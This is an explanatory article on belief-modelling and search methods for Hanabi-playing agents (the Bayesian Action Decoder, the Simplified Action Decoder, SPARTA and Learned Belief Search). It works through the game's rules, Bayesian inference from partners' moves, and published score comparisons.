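# Belief and search methods for Hanabi agents by Jakob Foerster and Meta AI

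## What problem does Hanabi pose, and who built these agents?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, in which everyone sees the other players' cards but not their own. Antoine Bauza designed it in 2010, and in 2013 it won the Spiel des Jahres, Germany's best-known board game award. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a benchmark for AI research, arguing that good play depends on working out what teammates believe and intend. Between 2018 and 2022, Jakob Foerster, who shared lead authorship of that paper with Bard, worked with a changing group of colleagues to develop five methods for playing Hanabi: the Bayesian Action Decoder, the Simplified Action Decoder, SPARTA, Learned Belief Search and piKL3. All five use a teammate's moves as evidence about hidden cards, and the last three also search for better moves during the game.

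### The two-player game

The deck has 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only their partner can see. Together the players build one stack per color, from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card they add, so a perfect score is 25.

A player has up to 20 possible actions on a turn: play one of five cards, discard one of five, name one of five colors, or name one of five ranks. Naming a color or rank is a hint that identifies every matching card in the partner's hand, which must contain at least one. A hint also gives information about the other cards, since any card not identified by a "red" hint cannot be red. The Hanabi Learning Environment, the standard software for this research, records all this for the agents by default, so they don't have to remember hints.

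Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack restores a token, but players may not discard when they have all eight. If someone plays a card that does not fit its stack, the players lose one of their three lives, and losing the third ends the game. The game also ends when all five stacks are complete, or after each player has taken one more turn once the last card is drawn.

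Hanabi is hard because hint tokens are scarce. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game: eight at the start, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. The team wants to play 25 cards, and identifying a card requires knowing both its color and its rank. One hint can cover several cards, but they conclude that there still aren't enough hints to identify every card. Discarding earns more tokens but can lose points. If both green 2s are discarded, for example, the team can't play any green card above the 1 and loses four points.

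### Literal and implied meaning

Players compensate for the shortage by inferring more from a hint than its literal content. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separate two levels of meaning. The literal content is a fact about the cards, which would be just as informative if the player had picked the hint at random. The implied meaning comes from the player's choice of that action over others, and a partner who knows how the player decides can use it to infer what the player saw.

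In an example from Bard and colleagues, a player holds a red 1, which can be played, and a yellow 1, which can't. A teammate points out the red card, revealing its color but not its rank. The teammate would have little reason to point out that card unless it was playable, so the player can play it with some confidence. The player might even wonder why the teammate didn't point out the 1s instead, and suspect that another card in the hand is a 1 that can't be played. According to Bard and colleagues, beginners already signal and play this way in their first game.

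A convention is a shared understanding that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal content. People can arrive at some conventions without discussing them, such as "hints point at playable cards." Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) contrast this convention with arbitrary codes in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*. In one such code, hinting a certain color means that the card in a certain position is playable, whatever its own color. Players who share a code like this can score very well together, but it can easily backfire with anyone else.

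*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much people depend on implied meaning in Hanabi, using replays of 425 games between people on hanab.live. For each of 9,017 plays, it computes the exact probability of failure given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. By this calculation, 31.4% of the plays should have failed, but only 5.3% did. The players weren't just choosing the card that looked safest, because the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time on the same turns. The gap would probably be smaller for casual players, since the site's community publishes its own convention system, and some pairs may also have been chatting, which cannot be ruled out from the logs. Still, a difference of 26 percentage points leaves little doubt that experienced partners convey more than the literal content of their hints.

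### One update, worked through

Suppose Ann and Bob have just started a game, no cards have been played, and Ann sees no red cards in Bob's hand. Bob tells Ann that exactly one of her cards is red. The deck has ten red cards, three of them 1s, and only a 1 is playable. Based only on the hint's literal meaning, Ann's red card is playable with probability 3/10.

Now bring in Bob's policy, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each action for every history he may have seen. Suppose that in positions like this one he names red 80% of the time if the card is a 1, and 10% of the time if it is any other red card. Ann multiplies each possibility by the chance that Bob would have acted as he did:

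- playable: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- not playable: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

The probability that the card is playable is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. If Bob paid no attention to rank when choosing hints, the two likelihoods would be equal and Ann's estimate would stay at 30%.

In general, let B(h) be Ann's belief, her probability for each hidden situation h, before Bob acts, and let π(a | h) be the probability that Bob's policy produces action a in that situation. After seeing a, her belief becomes

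P(h | a) = π(a | h) B(h) / Σ π(a | h′) B(h′),

where the sum runs over every situation h′ she still considers possible. Hu and Foerster (2020), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, place this rule at the core of interpreting what another agent does. If the partner's policy is deterministic, π is always 0 or 1 and the update turns into a filter: cross out every situation in which the partner would have acted differently, then rescale the rest. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, draw a case with three possible states. The partner plays A, would have played B in the middle state, and so two states remain.

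The same reasoning applies to plays, discards and hints that a player chooses not to give. If Bob has hint tokens to spare but discards instead of giving Ann a hint about her newest card, that card is less likely to be playable.

The calculation goes wrong if π is wrong. Suppose Bob actually uses red hints mostly for cards Ann should keep, so that the 80% and the 10% are swapped. The correct probability that her card is playable is then about 5%, but Ann believes it is 77% and will probably lose a life by playing it. Bard and colleagues describe a version of this failure in SmartBot, a strong hand-coded program that tracks such inferences by assuming every player follows SmartBot's rules. With other partners, it can rule out every possible identity for one of its own cards.

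### The formal setting

Researchers usually model Hanabi as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The game's true state includes both hands and the order of the deck, and each agent privately observes part of it. The agents act, the state changes, and the whole team gets the same reward, here one point for each successful play. Agent i's action-observation history, τᵢ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ), is everything it has seen and done so far, and its policy πᵢ chooses an action based on τᵢ alone. The aim is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward.

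During training, one program controls every seat and can pass any information between the agents, including hidden cards, but during play each agent has only its own history. This is usually called centralized training with decentralized execution. It lets each agent carry an exact model of its partner's policy in self-play, where copies of one agent, or agents trained together, fill all the seats. The update above is therefore valid in self-play. In cross-play, between agents that are different or were trained separately, and in play with people, an agent can only guess its partner's policy, π.

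Good Hanabi policies are hard to find even though a shared reward removes conflicts of interest. Bard and colleagues point out that in a two-player zero-sum game such as poker, any equilibrium policy guarantees a certain worst-case result. In Hanabi, a policy's value depends on the teammates' policies, and some equilibria are poor. In one poor equilibrium, nobody signals because nobody is listening, so there is nothing to listen for, and no player can improve the team's result alone. A signal's meaning also depends on every other situation in which it is used, so a learner that tries a new hint in one position can easily misjudge how useful the hint would be as part of a consistent code.

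Players also face the problem of beliefs about beliefs. Ann's calculation needed Bob's policy, but that policy depends on his whole history, including Ann's earlier moves and what he concluded from them about his own hand. To predict Bob, Ann needs a belief about Bob's belief, which depends in turn on what Bob thinks Ann believed, and the chain has no natural end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) built a general theory of agents that reason this way in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. Exact optimal solutions are computable only in the limit because the nesting can go on forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi approximate them by cutting off the nesting at a fixed depth.

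People can manage a few levels of this reasoning, at least in games with three or more players. In a move called a finesse, one player points out a 2 in the hand of the teammate two seats along. That teammate assumes it is the white 2, which is playable, but it is the red 2, and the red stack is empty. The player between them sees the red 2 and expects the mistake. The hint makes sense only if this middle player holds the red 1, probably as their newest card, and is meant to play it first. If all goes well, one hint token gets both red cards played.

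For software, the depth of the reasoning is only part of the difficulty. Even without any nesting, Foerster and colleagues count about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible joint hands at the start of a two-player game. They avoid the regress by using a public belief, which follows from common knowledge alone, so both players compute the same belief and neither has to model the other's version.

### Two ways to count a lost game

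Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, no matter how many cards it has played. Much of the early research let the team keep its points. Canaan and colleagues call these the strict and lenient schemes, and the choice between them can change the average score by a tenth of a point to several points.

| Two-player team | Average, points kept | Average, lost game scores zero |
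|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 24.17 | 23.92 |
| FireFlower (hand-coded) | 23.37 | 22.56 |
| SmartBot (hand-coded) | 23.09 | 22.99 |
| Two people | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| Two simple rule-based agents | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| A person and a rule-based agent | 12.1 | 7.2 |

The top three rows come from Foerster and colleagues, and the rest come from Fukushima and colleagues. FireFlower scores higher than SmartBot if teams keep their points after a third misplay, but lower if they lose them. Teams of a person and an agent score about the same as pairs of agents in the middle column but 3.5 points lower in the right-hand column, because 57% of the mixed teams' games ended on a third misplay.

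No fixed correction converts one column into the other, because the difference is the share of games lost multiplied by the average number of points on the table when a game is lost, and neither can be worked out from the average score alone. Rescoring the same games doesn't make the agents fully comparable either, because the counting rule also affects what an agent learns. An agent that keeps its points after losing has less reason to avoid the last misplay. Hu and Foerster note that the Bayesian Action Decoder was trained with the lenient count, and suggest that this may explain why it has so many perfect games for its strict average. Their paper and the later ones in the series score a lost game as zero. The piKL3 paper, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), declines to compare its results with an earlier test on people, partly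 because that test let teams keep their points.

### The five papers

Researchers at Oxford and DeepMind developed the Bayesian Action Decoder. Foerster, then at Oxford, did his part of the work at DeepMind, and his co-authors were Shimon Whiteson of Oxford and six DeepMind researchers, including Francis Song. The paper appeared as a preprint in November 2018 and at a conference in 2019, by which time Foerster had moved to Facebook AI Research. The next three methods came entirely from that lab. Hengyuan Hu and Foerster released the Simplified Action Decoder in December 2019, and Adam Lerer, Hu, Foerster and Noam Brown released SPARTA the same month. The same four released *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) in June 2021. Foerster joined Oxford's engineering department that fall, according to the university's *Jakob Foerster* page. The piKL3 paper, released in October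 2022, lists him at Oxford and Hu, David Wu, Lerer and Brown at Meta AI, the new name of Facebook's lab.

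## How do agents learn to signal through ordinary moves?

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards. To discover better moves, it must sometimes try moves other than its greedy action, the one it currently rates highest. But trying moves at random makes signaling harder. In the earlier example, Ann could infer something from Bob's hint only because his choice depended on her cards. She can't infer his reasons from a hint he picks at random, and if she can't distinguish his random hints from his deliberate ones, she has to discount them all. Hu and Foerster argue that this conflict between exploring and signaling adds to the usual difficulties of training several agents at once.

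### A small game with one good code

Foerster and colleagues reduced the problem to a two-step game. Each player gets a private card, 1 or 2, with equal probability. The first player chooses action A, B or C. The second player sees that choice, but not the first player's card, and also chooses A, B or C. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021) includes this game as one of six tiny test games and lists its payoffs in full. The table condenses them, and any reply not listed has a payoff of 0.

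| First player's card and action | Second player holds a 1 | Second player holds a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Card 1, action A or C | A pays 10 | C pays 10 |
| Card 2, action A | C pays 10 | A pays 10 |
| Card 2, action C | every reply pays 0 | A pays 10 |
| Either card, action B | B pays 8, A and C pay 4 | B pays 8, A and C pay 4 |

If both players always choose B, they score 8 without communicating. The team can score 10 every time only if the second player learns the first player's card from the first player's action, and the only code that allows this is for the first player to choose C with card 1 and A with card 2. If the first player swaps those two actions, the team averages 7.5, because it scores nothing when the first player holds a 2 and the second a 1.

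Players have trouble finding the good code by trial and error. Suppose they have settled on B and the first player tries A. If the second player still answers B, the team scores 0. If A carries no information about the card, even the second player's best reply averages only 5. So A looks worse than B until the second player knows what it means, which the second player can learn only if the first player uses A consistently.

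Some intermediate codes can also trap a learner. Choosing A with card 1 and B with card 2 scores 9 on average. If the first player then tries A with card 2, the second player reads it as card 1 and the team scores 0. To escape, the first player has to start signaling card 1 with C, which frees A for card 2 but doesn't raise the score by itself.

### Exploring with whole plans

The Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD, lets the team explore complete plans for signaling instead of single moves. The idea comes from control theory. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) studied systems whose controllers share only part of their information. They imagine a coordinator who knows only the shared part. The coordinator picks a prescription for each controller, which maps each possible private observation to an action. It can't pick the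 action directly because the right action depends on what the controller privately observes.

In the smallest example, two controllers each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each chooses between two actions. Each controller has 16 possible rules, which makes 256 pairs of rules to compare. The coordinator can instead treat the two values of the shared bit as separate problems, each with 16 pairs of prescriptions, and find an equally good solution by comparing only 32 pairs in all. The controllers don't need a separate coordinator, because each can run an identical copy of one.

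In BAD, the coordinator is a neural network that Foerster and colleagues call the public agent. When it is Bob's turn in a two-player game, the method works like this:

1. Both players compute the same public belief about the hidden cards from the hints, plays and discards so far. It leaves out what Bob can see in Ann's hand and what she can see in his.
2. The public agent takes this belief and the visible state of the game, and produces a map that gives Bob an action for every hand Ann might hold.
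3. Bob looks at Ann's actual hand, finds his action in the map and takes it.
4. Both players know the map, so they cross out every hand for which it gives a different action, and rescale the rest.

If B(f) is the public belief that Ann holds hand f, π̂ is the map and u is Bob's action, the last step is

B′(f) ∝ 1[π̂(f) = u] · B(f),

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the small game, the belief about the first player's card starts at 50–50. If the map is "C with 1, A with 2" and the first player chooses A, the belief in card 2 goes to 100%.

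Foerster and colleagues call the resulting problem the public belief Markov decision process. Its state is the public belief and the visible features of the game, its actions are whole maps, and its reward is the expected reward under the public belief. The next belief depends on every entry in the map, including the entries for hands Ann doesn't hold, because those determine what Bob's move rules out. This formulation turns signaling into an ordinary single-agent learning problem. A map that makes Bob's moves informative sharpens the belief, which tends to earn more points later, so the public agent learns to prefer such maps.

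The players still need to explore. For each possible hand, the network gives a probability for each action, and a random draw turns these probabilities into a definite map from hands to actions. Both players use the same random seed, which they share before the game, so they draw the same map. In the small game, if the draw happens to produce the good code, the second player can read an A correctly the first time it appears. The team can therefore try very different plans while keeping each move fully informative.

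### Making it fit Hanabi

The number of maps grows exponentially with the number of possible hands, so the network takes one hand as input and outputs the action probabilities for that hand alone, without listing the maps. Foerster and colleagues also keep a separate distribution for each of the ten card positions instead of tracking joint hands. Each distribution covers the 25 card identities and the possibility that the position is empty in the last round.

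To update these distributions, the program samples hands from the current belief, 3,000 at a time in training and 20,000 in the final test. For example, to update the likelihood that Ann's newest card is a red 1, the program takes the sampled hands with a red 1 in that position and finds the share for which the map gives Bob's actual move. It then multiplies the running likelihood of "red 1" by that share. Next, it corrects for card counts, so that if the last green 5 is almost certainly in one position, its probability elsewhere falls. For stability, the final belief gives 1% weight to a belief based only on hints and card counts.

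This belief can't express everything the players could infer, such as that exactly one of Ann's second and fourth cards is playable. Yet BAD also falls short in the small game, where Foerster and colleagues computed the belief exactly. It clearly beat a standard policy-gradient learner there, but Hu and Foerster put its average at about 9.5, and Sokota and colleagues report that it doesn't solve the game. This is probably because of how BAD searches for maps. It chooses the action for each private observation independently and improves the probabilities by gradient ascent, which guarantees only a local optimum. Sokota and colleagues solved all six of their tiny games by running Q-learning, which estimates the value of each choice, on whole maps.

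That approach doesn't scale to Hanabi. More generally, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that methods built on public information require too much computation as hidden information grows. Their program Ataraxos, which set new Hanabi records for two to five players, instead trains a network on self-play games to generate likely hidden cards.

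### What the Bayesian Action Decoder learned

In 100,000 two-player test games, under the lenient count, BAD averaged 24.174 and got a perfect score in 58.6% of games. The best recurrent baseline, a network that carries a memory from turn to turn, averaged 23.919, with 47.5% perfect games. It received card probabilities based on hints and counts, but had to infer any implied meaning itself. BAD's policy network had no memory apart from the belief, and it reached its score in 16.3 billion training steps, compared with 21.1 billion for the baseline. The comparison favors explicit inference, though the two networks also differed in other ways, and each score comes from the best agent in a larger group.

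Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information players had about their cards came through conventions. They compared each belief with the true hand and found that adding inference from moves cut the remaining uncertainty by roughly 40% compared with hints and card counts alone. That reduction isn't quite the same as a 40% share of all information gained, but either way players learned a lot about their cards through conventions.

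In one convention that was easy to spot, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable, whatever its color. The partner played that card on the next move in over 80% of cases. Players usually know least about their newest card, so a single hint that makes it safe to play is very efficient. After a hint of "white" or "blue", the partner discarded their newest card over 25% of the time. The agent also sometimes misplayed a card on purpose, losing a life to pass on information.

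David Wu, the piKL3 co-author who also wrote FireFlower, studied some of the games. Wu thought a "green" hint that didn't touch the newest card usually meant that the partner shouldn't discard that card. The agent protected valuable cards so reliably that when it did anything else, its partner could infer that the newest card wasn't a 5 or the last copy of a useful card. Wu found the early game very strong and most hints explainable, but saw slight mistakes near the end. In one case, a needless hint made the partner's belief less accurate, and the partner then discarded a useful 4. Wu suggested that training barely corrects late mistakes because they lose so few points on average. Foerster and colleagues describe these comments as anecdotal.

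People also use hints to point to cards that the hints don't touch. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared people with agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that builds up conventions in levels, starting from a level with none. They found that people's advantage was concentrated in this kind of hint, which none of the agents learned to use. The meaning of a particular hint can vary between agents. All the strongest agents that Foerster and colleagues examined used two colors to mean "play your newest card", but Bard and colleagues found that separate runs of another learning method reached similar scores with very different conventions. For example, some of their agents used the same rank hints to mark different card positions as playable.

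### How random moves blur a signal

BAD requires an explicit belief, code that encodes how Hanabi cards work, and repeated sampling. The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) drops all three and uses a recurrent network that has to learn an internal summary of what the other players' moves imply. Hu and Foerster motivate the method by working out how random exploration affects an ideal observer's belief.

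Let ε be the exploration rate and |U| the number of actions. Bob takes his greedy action with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks uniformly from all |U| actions. If u*(h) is his greedy action in situation h, his policy is

π(a | h) = (1 − ε) · 1[u*(h) = a] + ε/|U|.

The first term acts as a filter. The second is the same in every situation, so it carries no information about the cards. Now put this policy into the Bayesian update from the previous section, and let m be the total prior probability of the situations in which a is Bob's greedy action:

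P(h | a) = ((1 − ε) · 1[u*(h) = a] + ε/|U|) · B(h) / ((1 − ε)m + ε/|U|).

Situations that the filter would have crossed out now keep some of their probability. At ε = 1, Bob's moves are pure noise and Ann's belief doesn't change at all. In between, the total probability of the situations consistent with Bob's move is

((1 − ε) + ε/|U|) · m / ((1 − ε)m + ε/|U|).

Suppose Bob would deliberately give a certain hint only for hands with a combined prior probability of 1%. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and 20 actions, ε/|U| is 0.005. The numerator is 0.905 × 0.01 = 0.00905, and the denominator is 0.009 + 0.005 = 0.014, so Ann should assign those hands a probability of about 65%. The other 35% goes to hands for which Bob would have preferred another move. With a prior of 30%, the result would be almost 99%. Exploration therefore does the most harm to rare, specific signals, which could give Ann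 the most information.

SAD removes the blur by giving teammates one more input during training. On each turn, the acting agent works out its greedy action and may then explore by doing something else. The game carries out the exploratory move, and the other agents observe it as usual, but they also receive the greedy action. If they base their inference on the greedy action, the terms with ε disappear and the update becomes

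P(h | u*) = 1[u*(h) = u*] · B(h) / Σ 1[u*(h′) = u*] · B(h′).

In the example, the belief in the consistent hands rises to 100%. Agents can receive this extra message during training because training is centralized. In actual play, they stop exploring, so the move everyone sees is the greedy action. Each agent copies that move into the extra input, so players don't have to share any hidden information.

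When BAD tries a new signal, both players know the code being tried and can respond to it. But when a SAD agent tries a random hint, its partner also learns what the agent would normally have done, so the hint can't act as a trial signal in the same way. Hu and Foerster acknowledge that SAD doesn't explicitly explore the space of conventions. SAD still averaged 9.97 over 100 runs of the two-step game, against about 9.5 for the same kind of learner without its partner's normal move as an extra input.

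### The greedy action or the training setup?

For Hanabi, Hu and Foerster combined the greedy input with existing techniques. Their simplest baseline, independent Q-learning, trains a recurrent network to estimate the value of each player's possible actions, treating teammates as part of the environment. The second version, value decomposition, trains these estimates so that their sum across players predicts the team's reward. The third, SAD, adds the greedy input to value decomposition. The fourth adds an auxiliary task to SAD, in which the network predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown.

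They trained each version 13 times for each number of players and tested every final agent on 100,000 games under the strict count. The table gives the mean over the 13 runs and its standard error.

| Players | Independent Q-learning | Value decomposition | SAD | SAD with auxiliary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.77 ± 0.04 | 23.83 ± 0.03 | 23.87 ± 0.03 | 24.02 ± 0.01 |
| 3 | 23.02 ± 0.10 | 23.71 ± 0.06 | 23.69 ± 0.05 | 23.56 ± 0.07 |
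| 4 | 21.99 ± 0.09 | 23.03 ± 0.15 | 23.27 ± 0.16 | 22.78 ± 0.10 |
| 5 | 20.60 ± 0.11 | 21.18 ± 0.12 | 22.06 ± 0.23 | 21.47 ± 0.08 |

The greedy input clearly helps with five players, adding 0.88 points, but adds nothing with three. The two-player gain of 0.04 is about the size of its standard error, and the four-player gain of 0.24 isn't much more certain, though the share of perfect games also rises in both cases. The auxiliary task gives the clearest two-player improvement but lowers the mean for three to five players. Nobody tested the task with value decomposition alone, so we can't tell from the table whether its two-player benefit depends on the greedy input.

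The exploration rates may explain why the two-player effect is so small. The worked example used 0.1, the highest rate in training. Hu and Foerster spread the rates over 80 parallel processes, from 0.1 down to one in 100 million. By their formula, only 12 of the 80 explored on more than 1% of moves, and the average rate was about 0.7%. At that average, the same 1% signal would leave Ann about 97% sure instead of 65%, so there was much less uncertainty to remove.

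Most of the improvement over earlier learning agents came from the training setup. Bard and colleagues had tested Rainbow, a Q-learning agent without memory, which averaged 20.64 with two players. Hu and Foerster's best independent Q-learning run scored 23.97 and their best SAD run 24.01, so nearly all of the gain came without the greedy input. With five players, the best scores were 15.26 for Rainbow, 21.80 for value decomposition and 23.01 for SAD, so the greedy input accounted for about a sixth of the gain. The new setup had memory, prioritized replay of past games and far more data, with 6,400 games running at once on a single machine with two graphics processors. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) still describes independent Q-learning as the foundation of many leading Hanabi methods.

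Even with five players, agents can do as well as SAD without seeing teammates' greedy actions. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) trained agents without this input, using proximal policy optimization, a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy. During training, the network that estimated future reward could see the agent's own hidden cards. These agents averaged 23.04 with five players, compared with SAD's 22.06, and were at least level with SAD for every other team size. When the network couldn't see the hidden cards, the five-player average dropped to 20.75. The comparison with SAD isn't a direct test of the greedy input, because the learning algorithm was different and there were fewer runs, at least three per setting. But the results suggest that larger teams benefit from using hidden information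 in training, and that the greedy action is only one way to supply it.

The same limits appear in small games. Sokota and colleagues found that SAD solved four of their six tiny games, no more than value decomposition did. In a larger trading game, two players each hold one of 12 items and must tell each other which one by each sending one of 12 possible messages. SAD found a perfect code in none of 32 runs, while a method that searches over whole maps succeeded in 30. Seeing what a partner meant to do helps an agent read an existing code, but the team still has to find a good one. Hand-coded programs for three or more players avoid that search. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (Grooten, Poot and colleagues, 2022) describes how the best of these programs use modular arithmetic to pack a lot of information into a single hint.

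BAD's published average of 24.174 isn't directly comparable with the 24.08 of the best SAD run with the auxiliary task, because BAD's figure uses the lenient count. Under the strict count, the same BAD agent averages 23.92, which is 0.16 below SAD and slightly below the best independent Q-learning run. BAD still has more perfect games, 58.6% against 56.1%, and it trained under the lenient count, so the scores don't settle which method learns better conventions for two players. SAD has clearer practical advantages. It needs no explicit belief, doesn't rely on training a population of agents, and runs with up to five players. Hu and Foerster released their code and trained agents, and Lerer and colleagues used SAD as a blueprint policy for search.

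## How does search during play improve an agreed policy?

An agent like SAD chooses each move by running its network once. Search uses more computation on the current position, simulating what might follow each available move and picking the one that does best. Lerer and colleagues developed two search methods for cooperative games, together called SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents). Both start from a blueprint policy that the players agree on before the game, which can be learned or hand-coded.

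### One player searches

Suppose Ann searches and Bob always follows the blueprint. Bob then acts as a fixed part of the game, and Ann has a single-player problem to solve:

1. Ann keeps a list of every hand she could hold, with a probability for each. After each of Bob's moves, she deletes the hands for which the blueprint would have chosen a different move.
2. On her own turn, she draws hands from the list and runs rollouts for each legal action. In a rollout, she takes that action, and then both players follow the blueprint until the game ends.
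3. She averages the results for each action. If the best action beats the blueprint's choice by more than 0.05 points, she plays it. Otherwise, she plays the blueprint's choice.

Bob interprets all of Ann's moves as blueprint moves, so he may draw a false conclusion when she deviates. The rollouts include this mistake, because the simulated Bob interprets the move the same way. Ann deviates only if her move still looks better than the blueprint move despite this mistake.

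To save time, the program gives each action at least 100 rollouts, then drops any action whose average is clearly below the best action's. Together with the 0.05-point threshold, this cuts rollouts per turn by a factor of ten. With SmartBot as the blueprint, the threshold also raises the score slightly, even with many rollouts. Lerer and colleagues suggest that SmartBot's own moves may be more useful to later searches.

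### Why two searchers need a shared procedure

If Bob also searches, Ann's list becomes unreliable. She deletes hands by assuming that he followed the blueprint, but he may have deviated from it, so she could delete the hand she actually holds.

Lerer and colleagues tested this with two SmartBot players who each searched as if the other did not. Sometimes a player's list of possible hands ended up empty, because the blueprint would not have made the partner's move for any of them. To keep the games going, the researchers had each player allow for some uncertainty about the partner's policy. Without a threshold for deviating from the blueprint, the pair averaged about 14 points, compared with SmartBot's usual 22.99. The best of the 12 settings they tried used a threshold of 0.2 points and averaged 24.18, no better than SmartBot's 24.21 with one searcher.

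SPARTA's joint version avoids the problem by having the players agree on the blueprint and the exact search procedure, including its random seed. Suppose Ann searches and then discards a card. Her decision depended on Bob's hand, which he can't see. So Bob reruns her search for every hand he might hold and rules out those for which the rerun gives a different move. Ann has to do the same reruns, even though she can see his hand, because his later searches will depend on what he concluded from hers.

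Early in the game, Bob could hold nearly 10 million different hands, far too many to run a search for each. The players therefore set a limit on how many histories they will replay, and they can postpone the replay until the number falls below it. A hint from Ann, for instance, might cut 10 million possible hands to 100,000, and later moves may rule out more. Until the players finish the replay, Ann can keep searching while Bob follows the blueprint, so at least one player can always search. Setting the limit to zero gives the one-searcher method.

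### What search adds, and what it costs

Lerer and colleagues tested SPARTA on four two-player blueprints. The table shows average scores, with the share of perfect games in parentheses. Joint search used a limit of 2,000 histories.

| Blueprint | No search | One searcher | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-coded) | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| CloneBot (imitates search) | 23.32 (40.6%) | 24.37 (64.6%) | not tested |
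| Q-learning without memory | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| SAD | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

Letting one player search gives most of the improvement. Search helps weak blueprints most, but it doesn't fully close the gap with stronger ones. SmartBot with joint search still scores less than SAD with one searcher. Lerer and colleagues found no reliable statistics on top human players. Experienced players guessed that the best pairs might get perfect scores in 60% to 70% of games if that were their goal, which would put SAD with joint search slightly ahead of them.

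Adding a second searcher takes much more computation. With SmartBot, a game takes about 2 core-hours with one searcher and about 90 with joint search at a limit of 10,000. At that limit, the players can search on 86% of turns instead of 50%, and the average score rises to 24.48. That is 0.27 points more than with one searcher, but joint search uses over 1,000 times as many rollouts.

Lerer and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of search without running it in every game. They trained a network, CloneBot, on 1.3 million games in which one player searched on top of SmartBot. CloneBot kept only about a quarter of the gain from search. But when one player searched on top of CloneBot, the team scored 24.37, more than the original search had achieved, so alternating between search and imitation can build up improvements.

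One-player search also helps larger teams. It raised SAD's five-player average from 23.01 to 23.91. It even raised the four-player score of WTFWThat, a hand-coded program that uses modular arithmetic, from 24.83 to 24.96.

### What the guarantee is worth

Lerer and colleagues prove that search can't make the team's expected score much worse than the blueprint's, given enough rollouts:

V(search) ≥ V(blueprint) − 2TΔ|A| / √N.

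Here T is the maximum number of turns in a game, and |A| is the number of actions. Δ is the width of the range in which a rollout's total reward can fall. N is the total number of rollouts for one decision, and the proof divides them equally among the actions.

The proof starts with a single decision. Search picks the action with the highest estimated value. This action can be worse than the blueprint's only if the estimates are wrong, and then by at most twice the largest error. Each action gets N/|A| independent rollouts, so the errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Adding the possible losses over T turns gives the bound.

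Suppose a game lasts at most 65 turns, with a reward range of 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 rollouts per decision. The bound on the loss is then

2 × 65 × 25 × 20 / √10,000 = 650 points.

Since nobody can lose more than 25 points in Hanabi, this bound gives no practical assurance. Part of the excess comes from a simplification at the end of the proof, but even the sharper expression before that step gives about 197 points. The players would need about 4.2 billion rollouts per decision to bring the stated bound down to one point. The theorem does establish that four times as many rollouts halve the possible loss.

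The theorem also assumes exact beliefs, so it covers joint search but not two players searching independently. The evidence that a realistic amount of search helps comes from the test games.

### Learned Belief Search

SPARTA's exact list limits it to games with fairly little hidden information. *Learned Belief Search*, by Hu and colleagues, replaces the list with a neural network and removes two other large sources of computation. In this method, only one player searches.

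The belief network reads everything the searching player has seen and done, then predicts that player's hand one card at a time, from oldest to newest. Each prediction depends on the cards already predicted:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | τ) = P(c₁ | τ) × P(c₂ | c₁, τ) × … × P(cₙ | c₁, …, cₙ₋₁, τ),

where τ is the player's action-observation history and cᵢ is the i-th card. Because of this chain, the network can represent links between cards, unlike BAD's separate distributions. Hu and colleagues train it on games between copies of the blueprint, where the program knows the true hands. During play, the searcher samples hands from the network and throws out any that contradict the visible cards or the hints. If too few remain, the searcher plays the blueprint's move.

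Rollouts are also shorter. The program stops each one after a fixed number of moves, usually 16, instead of playing to the end, and adds the blueprint's estimate of the points still to come. The blueprint already has such an estimate because Hu and colleagues trained it by Q-learning.

The last change keeps private information out of the policy network's memory. In an ordinary recurrent network, Bob's memory depends on every card he has seen in Ann's hand, so each time Ann samples a new hand for a rollout, the program has to replay the game from the beginning to recompute Bob's memory. Hu and colleagues feed only public information into the recurrent part and feed the partner's hand into a separate part without memory. The program can then reuse the same stored memory for every sampled hand.

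The comparison between the method and exact one-player search covered games with five, six and seven cards per hand. The times are averages for a whole game on five processor cores and one graphics processor.

| Hand size | Blueprint | Exact search | Learned Belief Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cards | 24.08 | 24.52 (215 s) | 24.48 (47 s) |
| 6 cards | 24.57 | 24.82 (1,747 s) | 24.76 (42 s) |
| 7 cards, at most 4 hint tokens | 23.67 | ran out of memory | 24.26 (58 s) |

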